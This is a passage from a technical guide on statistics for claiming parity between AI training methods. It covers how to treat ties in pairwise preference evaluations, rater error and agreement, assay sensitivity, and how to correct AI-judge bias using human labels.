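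A developer who cannot do this might test many benchmarks and claim parity only on those that pass. That approach needs a correction for multiple testing. If the test method is truly worse than the reference method by exactly the margin on each of 20 independent benchmarks, it still has about a 40% chance of passing at least one.

A more useful compromise is to set a narrow margin for the average, such as 1 point, and a wider one for each benchmark, such as 3 points, and require the test method to meet every margin. With a flip rate of 10%, a 3-point margin needs about 870 questions for 80% power, or about 1,500 for the 96% power required on each of five benchmarks. Five benchmarks of 1,500 questions have 7,500 questions in total, which gives slightly less than 80% power for testing the average against a 1-point margin. If the test method meets every margin, the developer can claim that it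 loses less than 1 point on average and less than 3 points on each of the five benchmarks.

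## Counting ties in preference comparisons

Many qualities that people want from a language model, such as clear explanations, can't be scored against an answer key, so developers often measure them by pairwise preference evaluation. A rater (a person or another AI model) sees two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. The developer then computes a win rate for the test method and claims parity if the rate is not too far below 50%.

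Suppose raters compare the two models on 400 prompts, one judgment per prompt, and the test method gets 90 wins, 110 losses and 200 ties. Whether the test method passes can depend on how the developer handles the ties.

### Ways to treat a tie

Write W, L and T for the numbers of wins, losses and ties, and N for their total. The common rules are:

- **Drop the ties.** The win rate is W / (W + L), which estimates how often the test method wins when the rater has a preference. MPI-SWS's *Model Rankings*, a leaderboard, reports win rates of this kind.
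- **Count each tie as half a win.** The half-vote win rate is (W + T/2) / N. It estimates how often the test method would win if a coin toss settled every tie. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, describe this as a common heuristic.
- **Count ties against the test method.** The win rate is W / N, the share of all prompts on which the test method is strictly better.
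- **Forbid ties.** Raters must choose, and the win rate is the share of all prompts on which they choose the test method.
- **Model the ties.** A statistical model estimates the two methods' strengths and the tendency to tie together.

The table applies these rules to the example. For forced choice, it assumes that the raters who declared a tie would have picked at random and split evenly.

| Rule | Win rate | 95% interval | Win rate if the methods are equal |
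|---|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 45.0% | 38.1% to 51.9% | 50% |
| Half votes | 47.5% | 44.0% to 51.0% | 50% |
| Ties count against | 22.5% | 18.4% to 26.6% | 25% with half the prompts tied |
| Forced choice, random picks | 47.5% | 42.6% to 52.4% | 50% |
| Davidson model | 45.0% | 38.2% to 51.9% | 50% |
| Rao-Kupper model | 46.7% | 42.1% to 51.3% | 50% |

The standard error of the half-vote win rate comes from the paired formula in the previous section. A win corresponds to a gain, a loss to a loss, and a tie to a question on which the models agree. With F = (W + L) / N and D = (W − L) / N, the half-vote win rate is 50% + D/2 and its standard error is

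½ × √((F − D²) / N),

which is 1.76 points here. When there are few wins and losses, Tango's score interval for D is safer, and halving its ends gives the interval around 50%.

Counting ties against the test method makes a 50% benchmark meaningless, because even a model identical to the reference would score far below it. Counting ties in the test method's favor can also mislead readers. A developer could make the test method sound strong by writing that it "wins or ties on 72.5% of prompts", even though the reference method wins or ties on 77.5%.

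Medical researchers face the same choice when they compare patients in pairs. *Win Statistics in Observational Cancer Research* defines the win ratio as wins divided by losses, and the win odds as the same ratio after adding half of the ties to each side. According to *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*, the TRILUMINATE trial had a win ratio of 1.48 and win odds of 1.28. The win rate is therefore about 60% if ties are excluded and 56% if each tie counts as half a win. The article says that ignoring ties overestimates the effect. That is true if readers apply the win ratio to all pairs of patients, but the ratio is correct for the pairs that had a winner.

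### The margin depends on the tie rule

If the developer sets a margin of 7 points below 50%, the lower end of the interval must be above 43%. The interval that counts ties as half-votes shows non-inferiority because it starts at 44.0%, but the interval that excludes ties starts at 38.1%, which is too low.

It would be easy to conclude that half votes make better use of the data, since they use 400 comparisons instead of 200. But a tie contains no information about which method is better. The half-vote analysis passes because 7 points is a more lenient margin on its scale. If t is the share of ties, the two win rates are related by

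half-vote win rate − 50% = (1 − t) × (win rate without ties − 50%).

When half of the prompts are tied, a 7-point loss with ties counted as half votes equals a 14-point loss with ties excluded. The limit is therefore 43% with half votes or 36% without ties, and the test method passes on both scales. If the developer had meant 7 points with ties excluded, the half-vote limit would be 46.5%, and the test method would fail on both scales.

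A developer who tries both analyses with the same margin in points can report whichever one passes. The developer must therefore fix the tie rule and the margin together before anyone sees the results. The developer must also state which scale the margin is on, because converting it to the other scale requires the tie rate, which is unknown until the data are in. *The win ratio in cardiology trials* likewise treats defining an appropriate margin as a key step in adapting the win ratio to non-inferiority trials.

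Developers can judge a half-vote margin by doubling it, which shows how far losses can exceed wins. A 7-point margin accepts any result in which losses exceed wins by less than 14 per 100 prompts. With 50 ties per 100 prompts, 18 wins and 32 losses is exactly at the limit. Many developers who would accept "7 points" might hesitate at that gap. They can also compare the starting model with the reference method under the same tie rule. If the starting model has a half-vote win rate of 44%, a 7-point margin is too wide to show that the test method improves on the starting model.

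For most parity claims, it is better to count a tie as half a vote for each method, because users care about all their prompts and lose nothing when both answers are equally good. Dropping ties suits a narrower claim about the cases where people notice a difference. Publishing the numbers of wins, losses and ties lets readers apply either rule.

### What the tie models add

Both tie models extend the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each method a strength and sets its chance of winning in proportion to that strength. Let a be the strength of the test method and b that of the reference method. As Huang and colleagues set it out, the Davidson model (1970) has these probabilities:

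- Win for the test method: a / (a + b + ν√(ab))
- Loss: b / (a + b + ν√(ab))
- Tie: ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

A larger ν means more ties, but the ratio of wins to losses is a / b whatever the value of ν. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) therefore describes the model as two steps, where the first determines whether there is a tie and the second determines who wins if there isn't. For a single pair of methods, the estimated a / b is W / L. In the example this is 90 / 110, which gives the same 45% as dropping the ties, and ν is about 2.0.

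The Rao-Kupper model (1967) treats a tie as a difference too small for the rater to notice. It uses a threshold θ of at least 1:

- Win for the test method: a / (a + θb)
- Loss: b / (b + θa)
- Tie: the remaining probability

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points out that in this model, unlike in Davidson's, the ratio of wins to losses need not equal the ratio of strengths. In the example, θ is about 3.0 and a / (a + b) is 46.7%, which is the win rate the model predicts if raters could act on even the faintest difference. A comparison of two methods can't test this prediction, because the model's two free parameters let it fit any set of wins, losses and ties exactly.

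These models therefore add little to the simpler rules for a parity claim about two methods. They are more useful for ranking many models from incomplete comparisons, though even then they may not change the order. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) notes that when the comparisons are balanced, Davidson's model ranks competitors in the same order as giving two points for a win and one for a tie, which is the half-vote order. The estimated distances between competitors do change, and a margin applies to those distances.

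The threshold idea also explains how model A can tie with B, and B with C, when A and C do not tie, a pattern that Huang and colleagues describe as a contradiction. If raters overlook small differences, they can miss the one between A and B and the one between B and C but still notice the larger difference between A and C. A developer therefore cannot claim parity with the reference method just by showing that both methods tie with a third.

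### What a tie means

Raters may declare a tie because the answers are equally good, but also because the prompt was too easy to separate the models, they did not look closely, or the scale was too coarse to record a difference.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Rating systems such as Elo move two models' ratings closer together after a draw. Tang and colleagues replayed about 160,000 votes in chronological order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws.

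Skipping rating updates after draws raised prediction accuracy by an average of 0.5% to 3.0%, depending on the rating system, even though the predictions still included draws. Skipping the same number of votes at random had almost no effect. These gains are relative, and they are small in absolute terms. On votes about search tools, for example, Elo's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%.

They also had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for prompts with the lowest difficulty rating and 1.35 times as likely for those with the lowest subjectivity rating. The gap between the two models' own ratings made almost no difference to how likely a draw was.

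Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found a stronger link between ties and closeness, also in Chatbot Arena data. Among pairs of models with at least 200 wins and losses between them, the median tie rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% for pairs whose win rate, excluding ties, was within 10 points of 50%. Lee measured closeness using the votes between the two models, which is more relevant to a parity claim than the overall ratings Tang and colleagues compared. But the evidence is thin, because Lee's main analysis covers only 34 pairs, six of which were within 10 points of 50%.

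Neither study suggests that a parity claim should ignore ties. If both models do well on an easy prompt, a user loses nothing by switching to the cheaper one. But easy prompts tend to produce more ties, so the half-vote win rate depends on the choice of prompts. Suppose the developer in the example adds 400 easy prompts and every one is a tie. The half-vote win rate rises from 47.5% to 48.8%, and its interval narrows to between 47.0% and 50.5%. The test method now passes with a 5-point margin, which it failed before, although raters with a preference still favor the reference method by 110 to 90. The prompts should therefore resemble those that users will send, and the developer should choose them before the comparison.

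Some criteria produce so many ties that a margin suited to overall quality is useless for them. The table shows how often human annotators declared ties in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for testing AI judges in seven languages.

| Language | Overall quality | Naturalness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13.8% | 46.5% | 96.0% |
| Urdu | 33.5% | 41.0% | 99.0% |
| Hindi | 2.0% | 2.5% | 85.5% |
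| French | 4.9% | 95.1% | 99.0% |

When 99% of comparisons are ties, the half-vote win rate must lie between 49.5% and 50.5%. A test method that lost every untied comparison on safety would therefore still meet a 7-point margin. The number of harmful answers, with its own margin, is a better basis for a claim about safety.

The difference in naturalness between French and Hindi is also hard to explain by the answers alone, and may mean that the two groups of annotators used the tie option differently. An annotator who clicks "tie" to save time moves the half-vote win rate toward 50%, which helps the parity claim. Random choices between the two answers have a similar effect, which the next section covers. Developers should check each annotator's tie rate and investigate any that is unusually high.

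Giving raters separate options for "both good" and "both bad" also helps. Either answer counts as half a vote for each model, but a large share of "both bad" answers suggests that the prompts were too hard to separate the models.

### Ties that come from a coarse scale

An AI judge can compare two answers directly, or score each one separately so that the developer can compare the scores. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested both methods on the same 7,000 pairs of answers, with GPT-5 as the judge. When scoring answers separately, the judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. In the direct comparison, it could answer A, B or tie. Landesberg measured accuracy against reference scores that came with the data.

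| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference, without ties | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement with ties counted as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |

In 3,662 pairs, the two answers received equal scores when scored separately, although the reference preferred one of them. When the judge compared the answers in these pairs directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of them and was right 78.5% of the time. The judge could therefore detect a difference in most of the tied pairs. The overall agreement figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which made them easy to judge.

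Such a change in the tie rate can change whether a parity claim holds. Suppose the test method wins 45% of untied comparisons under either way of judging. Its half-vote win rate is 45.2% with direct comparison, where 3.9% of comparisons are ties, and 48.0% with separate scores, where 59.8% are ties. If the margin is 4 points below 50%, the method is within the margin with separate scores but not with direct comparison. A developer who uses separate scores should therefore set the margin in score points instead of turning the scores into wins and ties.

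However, a finer scale is not always better, because it may record differences unrelated to quality. In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) ranked nine programs that detect toxic text. For each text, the program whose confidence value was closer to the right answer won the comparison. This rewarded extreme confidence values, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of −0.23 with accuracy. Rounding every value to 0 or 1 turned 88% of the comparisons into ties but raised the correlation to 0.93. On another task, sorting text into five levels of sentiment, rounding lowered the correlation from 0.90 to 0.69.

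### Whether to allow ties

The main argument for forced choice is that raters who would declare a tie can often still pick the better output. Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GenArena*, had an AI judge compare generated images that people had already compared. On pairs where people had picked a winner, the judge declared a tie 38% to 39% of the time when ties were allowed, and it agreed with people 54.9% of the time, compared with 83.9% under forced choice.

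That comparison overstates the benefit because it counts every tie as an error. When the judge picked a winner, it was right about 89% of the time, and settling its ties by coin toss would have brought its overall accuracy to about 74%. Forced choice still did better than a coin toss would have. If the judge's other answers stayed the same, it must have been right on about 75% of the pairs it would otherwise have called ties, close to the 78.5% in Landesberg's experiment.

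These hidden preferences matter for parity claims because ties can hide a loss for the test method. Suppose the raters behind the 200 ties in the example would have favored the reference method by 110 to 90 if forced to choose. The test method's win rate would then be 45.0% of 400 comparisons, with an interval from 40.1% to 49.9%, and the method would fail a parity test with a 7-point margin.

The argument against forced choice is that some answers are equally good. If raters then pick at random, they add noise. In the example, this noise widens the interval so that it starts at 42.6%, just below the 43% limit, and the test method fails even though the expected win rate is the same as with half votes. Raters may instead favor the longer answer or the one shown first, and this habit then looks like a difference in quality. The 83.9% accuracy that Li and colleagues report doesn't measure this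 problem, because it excludes the pairs that people had judged equal.

Forced choice can also make raters seem to have firm preferences when they do not. *Mind the Gap* (2026) studied the preferences that 24 language models state about themselves. When the options included "equal preference" and "depends", every model chose one of these at least 48% of the time. Forced choice would have recorded a preference in all of those cases.

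Li and colleagues use a good compromise for AI judges. The judge can't declare a tie, but it compares every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If it picks the same answer both times, that answer wins. Otherwise, the pair counts as a tie. This method counts slight preferences when they are consistent, and a judge that always picks the answer shown first produces only ties. The method doesn't remove other biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

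If human raters can declare a tie and are then asked "which way would you lean?", the developer gets data both with and without ties. The developer still has to choose in advance which kind the parity claim will use. In a study of AI and human feedback that a later section re-analyzes, raters had to rank answers without ties, so readers can't tell how many of those rankings reflect a real preference.

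### How many comparisons a parity claim needs

If the methods are equal, the number of comparisons for a non-inferiority test at the 2.5% level with 80% power is:

- With half votes: N = 1.96 × (1 − t) / m²
- Without ties: W + L = 1.96 / m², so the total is N = 1.96 / ((1 − t) × m²)

The factor is a quarter of the 7.85 from the previous section, and it is close to the critical value of 1.96 only by coincidence. For an equivalence test, the factor is 2.63. At the 5% level, the factors are 1.55 for non-inferiority and 2.14 for equivalence. The table shows the total number of comparisons for a non-inferiority test at the 2.5% level.

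| Margin | No ties | Half votes, 20% ties | Half votes, 50% ties | Ties dropped, 20% ties | Ties dropped, 50% ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 400 | 320 | 200 | 500 | 800 |
| 5 points | 785 | 630 | 390 | 980 | 1,570 |
| 3 points | 2,180 | 1,740 | 1,090 | 2,730 | 4,360 |
| 2 points | 4,910 | 3,920 | 2,450 | 6,130 | 9,810 |

Half votes appear to need far fewer comparisons because, again, the margin is more lenient. With 50% ties, a 7-point margin with half votes and the matching 14-point margin without ties both need 200 comparisons. If raters must choose and pick at random when they see no difference, the "no ties" column applies.

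As with benchmark questions, the developer should subtract any expected loss from the margin. For example, if the expected true half-vote win rate is 48%, which is 2 points below 50%, and the margin is 7 points, the developer should use the row for 5 points. These counts are for one judgment per prompt. Repeated judgments of the same prompt add less information than judgments of new prompts.

Lee's study calculates how many judgments are needed to detect a difference between two models. It drops ties and gives the number of remaining judgments as 2.63 / δ² for 90% power, where δ is the distance of the win rate from 50%. An equivalence test with a margin of δ needs the same number for 80% power if the models are equal, so Lee's results also show how many judgments a parity claim would need.

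In the Chatbot Arena data, the six close pairs had a median δ of 7.2 points, which requires 506 judgments. On MT-Bench, a fixed set of prompts, three of the 15 pairs were within 10 points. Their median δ was 3.7 points, which requires almost 1,900 judgments. Lee concludes that inconclusive human evaluations often result from too few judgments.

Lee also found that 14% of comparisons in image data and 41% in computer code data were within 10 points of 50%. These shares are unreliable because a comparison needed only 10 judgments to be included. With 10 judgments, the result for two equally good models would be more than 10 points from 50% about a third of the time.

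The study also tested how the tie rule affects the result, using the δ that only a tenth of the pairs fall below.

| Tie rule | δ (points) | Judgments needed, according to Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 13.3 | 186 |
| Half votes | 10.5 | 300 |
| Ties count against one model | 9.3 | 385 |

The figure of 300 is probably too high. It seems to use the variance of wins and losses alone, but scores vary less when ties count as half votes, because a tie always scores one half. If ties explain the whole drop from 13.3 to 10.5 points, about 21% of judgments are ties. Collecting 186 wins and losses then takes about 235 judgments in total, and the test that counts ties as half votes also requires about 235. Counting ties as half votes therefore does not make a difference harder to detect.

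When ties are frequent, developers need more comparisons to tell models apart under either rule, because fewer judgments show a preference. Levtsov and Ustalov also found that rankings took many more comparisons to stabilize when ties were common.

Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments to estimate δ. That is too few to show whether two models are close. In Lee's worked example, 50 judgments give a win rate of 56%, with a 95% interval from about 42% to 70%. For a parity claim, the developer already has the margin and needs the pilot mainly to estimate the tie rate. If 50 of 100 pilot comparisons are ties, the true tie rate is probably between 40% and 60%, and a cautious plan uses whichever end requires more comparisons. With a 7-point margin, the developer needs about 240 comparisons if ties count as half votes (assuming 40% ties) and about 1,000 if the developer drops them (assuming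 60%).

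## Disagreement among raters and whether the evaluation can detect a difference

Random variation in questions and training runs widens the confidence interval, which makes a parity claim harder to support. Rating errors can make the claim easier to support, because when raters pick the worse answer by mistake, the better method's win rate moves toward 50%. A developer may then miss a real improvement when testing for a difference, or a real loss when testing for parity.

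The FDA gives the same warning about drug trials. Sloppy work, which can make a superiority trial fail, can also make a non-inferiority trial succeed when it should not. The European Medicines Agency adds that patients on the weaker drug may take more of some additional medicine and so do as well as the other patients. Similarly, if an AI evaluation lets models retry failed tasks, the weaker model can reach the same score by retrying more.

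### Assay sensitivity

Assay sensitivity is the ability of an evaluation to detect a real difference between methods. Under the FDA's more specific definition, a trial has assay sensitivity if the established drug would have beaten a placebo by at least M1, the drug's assumed effect, had the trial included a placebo group.

US regulations have stated since 1985 that two drugs can look similar because both worked or because neither did. *A victim of its own progress* describes how the second case can arise in migraine prevention, where about 21% of patients on placebo improve by at least half, with wide variation between trials. If the established drug does no better than placebo in a trial, an inert drug will appear non-inferior to it. The FDA warns that non-inferiority trials may be uninformative for depression, anxiety and insomnia, because even well-designed trials for these conditions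 often fail to distinguish an effective drug from placebo.

Two AI models can get similar ratings because both training methods taught them to write accurate technical answers, or because the raters spent only ten seconds on each answer and could not have noticed an error.

### How label errors shrink a difference

Let w be the true win rate, the share of prompts on which careful judgment would favor the test method, and leave out ties for simplicity. The label error rate e is the probability that a rater's choice differs from the careful one. The test method gets a vote if it deserves one and the rater is right, or if it does not deserve one and the rater is wrong:

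observed win rate = w(1 − e) + (1 − w)e

Rearranging gives

observed win rate = 1/2 + (1 − 2e)(w − 1/2).

With e = 0.25, the factor 1 − 2e is one half, so a true win rate of 60% appears as 55% and a true 40% appears as 45%. A 5-point margin on the observed votes therefore allows a true loss of up to 10 points. If raters guess, e is 0.5 and every comparison shows a 50% win rate. Careless ties have a similar effect.

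Grading answers as right or wrong has the same problem. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* explains that misclassifying a yes-or-no outcome equally often in both groups of a trial biases the result toward no difference.

Developers rarely know e, but they can estimate it from how often two raters agree. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − e)² + e². For e = 0.25 this is 62.5%. If a is the observed share of agreement, then

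1 − 2e = √(2a − 1).

With 75% agreement between raters, their errors shrink the measured difference to 0.71 of the true one, so a 5-point margin allows a true loss of 7.1 points. With 90% agreement, the same margin allows a true loss of 5.6 points. This conversion is valid only if raters make errors independently and equally often.

### More prompts or more raters

Collecting more prompts does not remove the bias and can make a wrong pass more likely. Suppose the true win rate is 40%, e is 0.25 and the margin is 7 points, so the test method should fail. The observed win rate averages 45%, which is inside the margin. With 400 prompts, the interval is usually too wide for the test method to pass, so it wrongly passes only about 12% of the time. That rises to about 72% with 4,000 prompts and about 98% with 10,000.

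Having several raters judge each prompt reduces the bias. If three raters each err independently with probability e, their majority is wrong when at least two of them are, which has probability 3e² − 2e³. For e = 0.25, this is about 0.16.

| Raters per prompt (majority vote) | Label error rate | A true 60% appears as | True loss allowed by a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 55.0% | 10.0 points |
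| 3 | 15.6% | 56.9% | 7.3 points |
| 5 | 10.4% | 57.9% | 6.3 points |
| 9 | 4.9% | 59.0% | 5.5 points |

Majority voting cannot correct errors that raters share. Suppose that every rater makes the same mistake on 15% of prompts, perhaps because an answer is confident but false, and that independent mistakes on the other prompts bring each rater's total error rate to 25%. The majority vote of three raters is then wrong on 18% of prompts, and adding more raters cannot bring that below 15%.

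### What agreement measures show

Papers report agreement in several ways:

- **Raw agreement** is the share of cases in which two raters make the same choice. It can be high by chance. If each of two raters labels a random 5% of answers as harmful, they agree 90.5% of the time although their labels mean nothing.
- **Cohen's kappa** corrects for this. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), which is zero in the example.
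- **Krippendorff's alpha** is 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). It also works with more than two raters, missing ratings and numerical scales, where a near miss can count as a smaller disagreement.
- **Kendall's W** measures agreement among rankings. For m raters who rank n answers, add up the ranks that each answer receives, and let S be the sum of the squared deviations of these totals from their average. Then W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)). Identical rankings give 1, but random rankings give 1/m on average, so a W of 0.33 from three raters is what pure guessing would produce.

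When raters choose between two answers that each win about half the time, kappa and alpha are both approximately (1 − 2e)², where e is each rater's error rate. Label errors multiply the true difference by 1 − 2e, which is approximately the square root of either statistic. With an alpha of 0.2, this factor is 0.45, so a 5-point margin on the measured difference allows a true loss of about 11 points.

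Values this low are common. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) measured human agreement in 20 datasets. Alpha was below 0.2 in most of the datasets where people compare AI outputs. It was 0.28 for a dataset of text answers, 0.12 for two sets of images and 0.01 for one set of computer-generated speech.

High agreement does not prove that raters are right. In the example with shared errors, two raters agree 82% of the time. The conversion formula then gives an error rate of about 10%, but the true rate is 25%.

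Low agreement in a parity study is also hard to interpret, because the agreement figure alone cannot show whether the answers were similar or the raters were inattentive. Raters disagree more when two answers are nearly equal, and a developer who claims parity expects nearly equal answers. If raters make errors mainly on such pairs, those errors matter little to users.

### When disagreement reflects taste

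The label-error formula treats every disagreement as a mistake, but people may disagree without either side being wrong, as when some prefer short answers and others prefer detail.

Correcting for "errors" can then give absurd results. Suppose 45% of people prefer the test method's style on every prompt, 55% prefer the reference method's, and nobody makes mistakes. The test method's win rate is 45%, which is within a 7-point margin. But two raters agree only 50.5% of the time, so the formula gives an error rate of 45% and a "corrected" win rate of 0%. The corrected figure measures the share of prompts on which the majority prefers the test method, rather than how often people prefer it.

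Showing raters some of the same pairs again a few weeks later helps separate taste from error. If they repeat their own choices 95% of the time but often disagree with each other, most of the disagreement comes from stable differences between raters. Applying the conversion formula to the 95% gives a random error rate of 2.6%. If they contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, they are probably guessing. The check doesn't catch a rater who always picks the longer answer, because that rater is also consistent. Giving raters more time, or having an expert point out factual errors, shows whether they would change their minds.

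When groups of users have real differences in taste, results should be reported separately for each group. If half of users choose the test method 65% of the time and the other half choose it 35% of the time, the overall win rate is 50%, yet switching to the test method would leave half the users worse off. In simulations, Omar and colleagues found that an AI annotator that followed the larger of two groups passed their test at high rates, even though it did not represent the smaller group. They recommend testing each group separately when its perspective matters.

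### Include the starting model

The best remedy is a three-arm study that compares the test method, the reference method and the starting model under the same conditions. *Testing non-inferiority of a new treatment in three-arm clinical trials* points out that a trial without a placebo cannot demonstrate assay sensitivity from its own data. The European Medicines Agency calls the three-arm design scientifically ideal, and the ethical objection to placebos does not apply to AI models.

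The order of the tests matters. Scharpenberg and Brannath (2023), in *Simultaneous confidence intervals for an extended Koch-Röhmel design in three-arm non-inferiority trials*, build on a design in which the new drug must beat placebo before the non-inferiority test. They note that this does not guarantee that the reference drug worked well enough for non-inferiority to mean much. A developer should therefore require three results:

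1. The reference method beats the starting model.
2. The test method beats the starting model.
3. The test method is non-inferior to the reference method.

The two comparisons with the starting model can be smaller than the parity comparison. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* recommends making the active groups larger than the placebo group, which keeps the comparison between the two drugs precise. If the reference method wins 65% of votes against the starting model, 100 comparisons give about 85% power, whereas the parity comparison needs about 400 for a 7-point margin.

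The size of the reference method's advantage also helps show whether the evaluation can detect a difference. In drug trials, the European Medicines Agency expects the reference treatment's advantage to be similar to that in earlier trials. If careful raters preferred the reference method's answers 70% of the time in an earlier study and the new raters do so 55% of the time, the margin above an even split has fallen from 20 percentage points to 5, and the new evaluation may have lost three-quarters of its sensitivity. The smaller margin could also mean that the reference method's training went wrong, which would make it a poor reference for the comparison.

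A third benefit is that random label errors largely cancel out of the effect retained, which is the share of the reference method's improvement that the test method achieves. If the reference method's true advantage over the starting model is 20 points and the test method's is 12, an error rate of 25% reduces them to 10 and 6, but the share is still 60%.

### Plant pairs of known quality

Raters who can tell a trained model from the starting model may still miss a difference as small as the margin. A developer can test for this by mixing in pairs where one answer is known to be worse, without telling the raters which pairs these are. For example, the developer could create the worse answer by changing one figure in a correct answer or removing a necessary warning.

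*Dose reduction and withdrawal strategy for TNF-inhibitors*, the design of an arthritis trial, notes that including a third group that receives a clearly inferior treatment can help show that a trial is able to detect a difference (assay sensitivity). The researchers decided against a third group, partly because earlier trials had shown that their outcome measures could detect differences. An AI developer could make the same argument for a rating procedure that has already detected small differences between similar models.

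The planted faults should resemble those the cheaper method might cause. Obvious faults make the raters seem more accurate than they are. If raters choose wrongly on 50 of 200 planted pairs, the estimated error rate is 25%, with a 95% interval from about 19% to 31%.

### Correct the estimate or tighten the margin

Once developers know e, they can multiply the margin by 1 − 2e. When e is 0.25, a true margin of 7 points becomes 3.5 points on the observed votes. They can instead divide the observed distance from 50%, and its standard error, by 1 − 2e. Both approaches lead to the same conclusion when e is known exactly.

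Suppose the test method wins 48% of 400 comparisons. Without a correction, the 95% interval runs from 43.1% to 52.9%, so the method passes with a margin of 7 points, which requires the lower end to be above 43%. With the correction, the win rate is 46% and the interval runs from about 36% to 56%, so the method clearly fails.

When e is itself an estimate, the developer can test whether

(observed win rate − 50%) + (1 − 2e)m

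is above zero. If SE is the standard error of the observed win rate and SEₑ that of the error rate, the standard error of this expression is √(SE² + 4m²SEₑ²). With 200 planted pairs the second term adds little. In the example, the estimate is 1.5 points and the lower end of its interval is −3.5, so the method still fails. For 80% power when the methods are equal, the study would need about 1,800 comparisons, compared with 400 if the raters made no errors.

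If the developer makes this correction, judging more prompts once each is more efficient than majority voting. With e = 0.25 and 1,200 judgments in total, the corrected win rate has a standard error of 2.9 points for 1,200 prompts judged once each, compared with 3.6 points for 400 prompts judged by three raters. Majority voting is still safer if the estimate of e is unreliable, because the result depends less on the correction.

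### Resample prompts and raters

Even accurate raters differ in taste, so a result from ten raters may not hold for others. Suppose ten raters judge 100 prompts each, and the test method's win rate varies across raters with a standard deviation of 5 points. The choice of raters alone contributes a standard error of 5/√10, or 1.6 points, about as much as the 1,000 judgments contribute. Together they give a 95% interval that extends 4.4 points to either side, compared with 3.1 points if the differences among raters are ignored. Giving the same ten raters more prompts cannot bring it below 3.1 points.

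The bootstrap that resamples training runs and questions can resample raters and prompts instead. In each round, a judgment's weight is the number of times its prompt was drawn multiplied by the number of times its rater was drawn. With only three raters, the interval will be too narrow, for the same reason as with two or three training runs. The bootstrap doesn't remove the bias from label errors, so the correction is still needed.

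Recruiting many raters for a few prompts each is good for this purpose, but it makes individual raters hard to assess. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people judged only ten pairs each, far too few to test for each person whether an AI judge could replace them.

### AI judges

An AI judge can rate 10,000 pairs cheaply, but it is a single rater with its own habits. Asking it again reproduces those habits, and other AI judges may share them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge's errors with two numbers. Sensitivity, q₁, is the probability that it accepts a correct answer, and specificity, q₀, is the probability that it rejects a wrong one. If the judge has the same q₁ and q₀ for both models, it shrinks their true difference by the factor

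J = q₁ + q₀ − 1.

When q₁ and q₀ both equal 1 − e, J is 1 − 2e, the factor from the label-error formula.

A judge's error rates may also differ between the two models, which is worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro questions. In biology, Gemma was truly 4.8 points better, but the judge, Mistral Large, was poor at recognizing Gemma's wrong answers and put Gemma 12.7 points behind (interval 7.9 to 17.3). If Qwen had been the test method, it would have passed a non-inferiority test at any margin despite being almost 5 points worse. In mathematics, the models differed by 0.3 points, but the same judge gave a significant gap of 4.6 points.

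#### Correction with human labels

Developers can correct an AI judge if people label some of the same answers. The sensitivity-specificity correction, also known as the Rogan-Gladen estimator, converts the share p that the judge accepts into

(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this correction on GPT-5.4's judgments of whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. If such a judge flagged 5% of cases, the corrected share would be only 2.2%, so even a good judge can more than double the apparent rate of something rare. The paper's bootstrap resampled the reviewed papers and redrew the sensitivity and specificity in every round, so the interval included the uncertainty of the correction.

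Prediction-powered inference is a simpler method. The judge rates every comparison, people rate a random subset, and the developer subtracts the judge's average error on that subset from the judge's overall result. A variant called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when its ratings are poor predictors of the human ratings.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance in large samples than the sensitivity-specificity correction. The table applies the paper's formulas to 10,000 comparisons, 400 of which also have human labels, and shows the standard error of a win rate near 50%, in percentage points.

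| Method | Judge matches people on 75% | Judge matches people on 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 400 human labels, no judge | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Sensitivity-specificity correction | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| PPI++ | 2.2 | 1.6 |

Without correction, the judge's estimate would have a standard error of 0.5 points but would be biased. With a judge that matches people 75% of the time, the sensitivity-specificity correction is less precise than using the human labels alone. PPI++ makes the estimate from the 400 human labels about as precise as one from 530 human labels alone. Most of the precision still comes from the human labels, so a developer should plan the study around them.

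Lee and colleagues show that the sensitivity-specificity correction stays unbiased when the proportion of correct answers differs between the labeled subset and the full set, provided that q₁ and q₀ stay the same, whereas prediction-powered inference can then be biased. A developer can avoid this problem by picking the labeled subset at random from the actual comparison.

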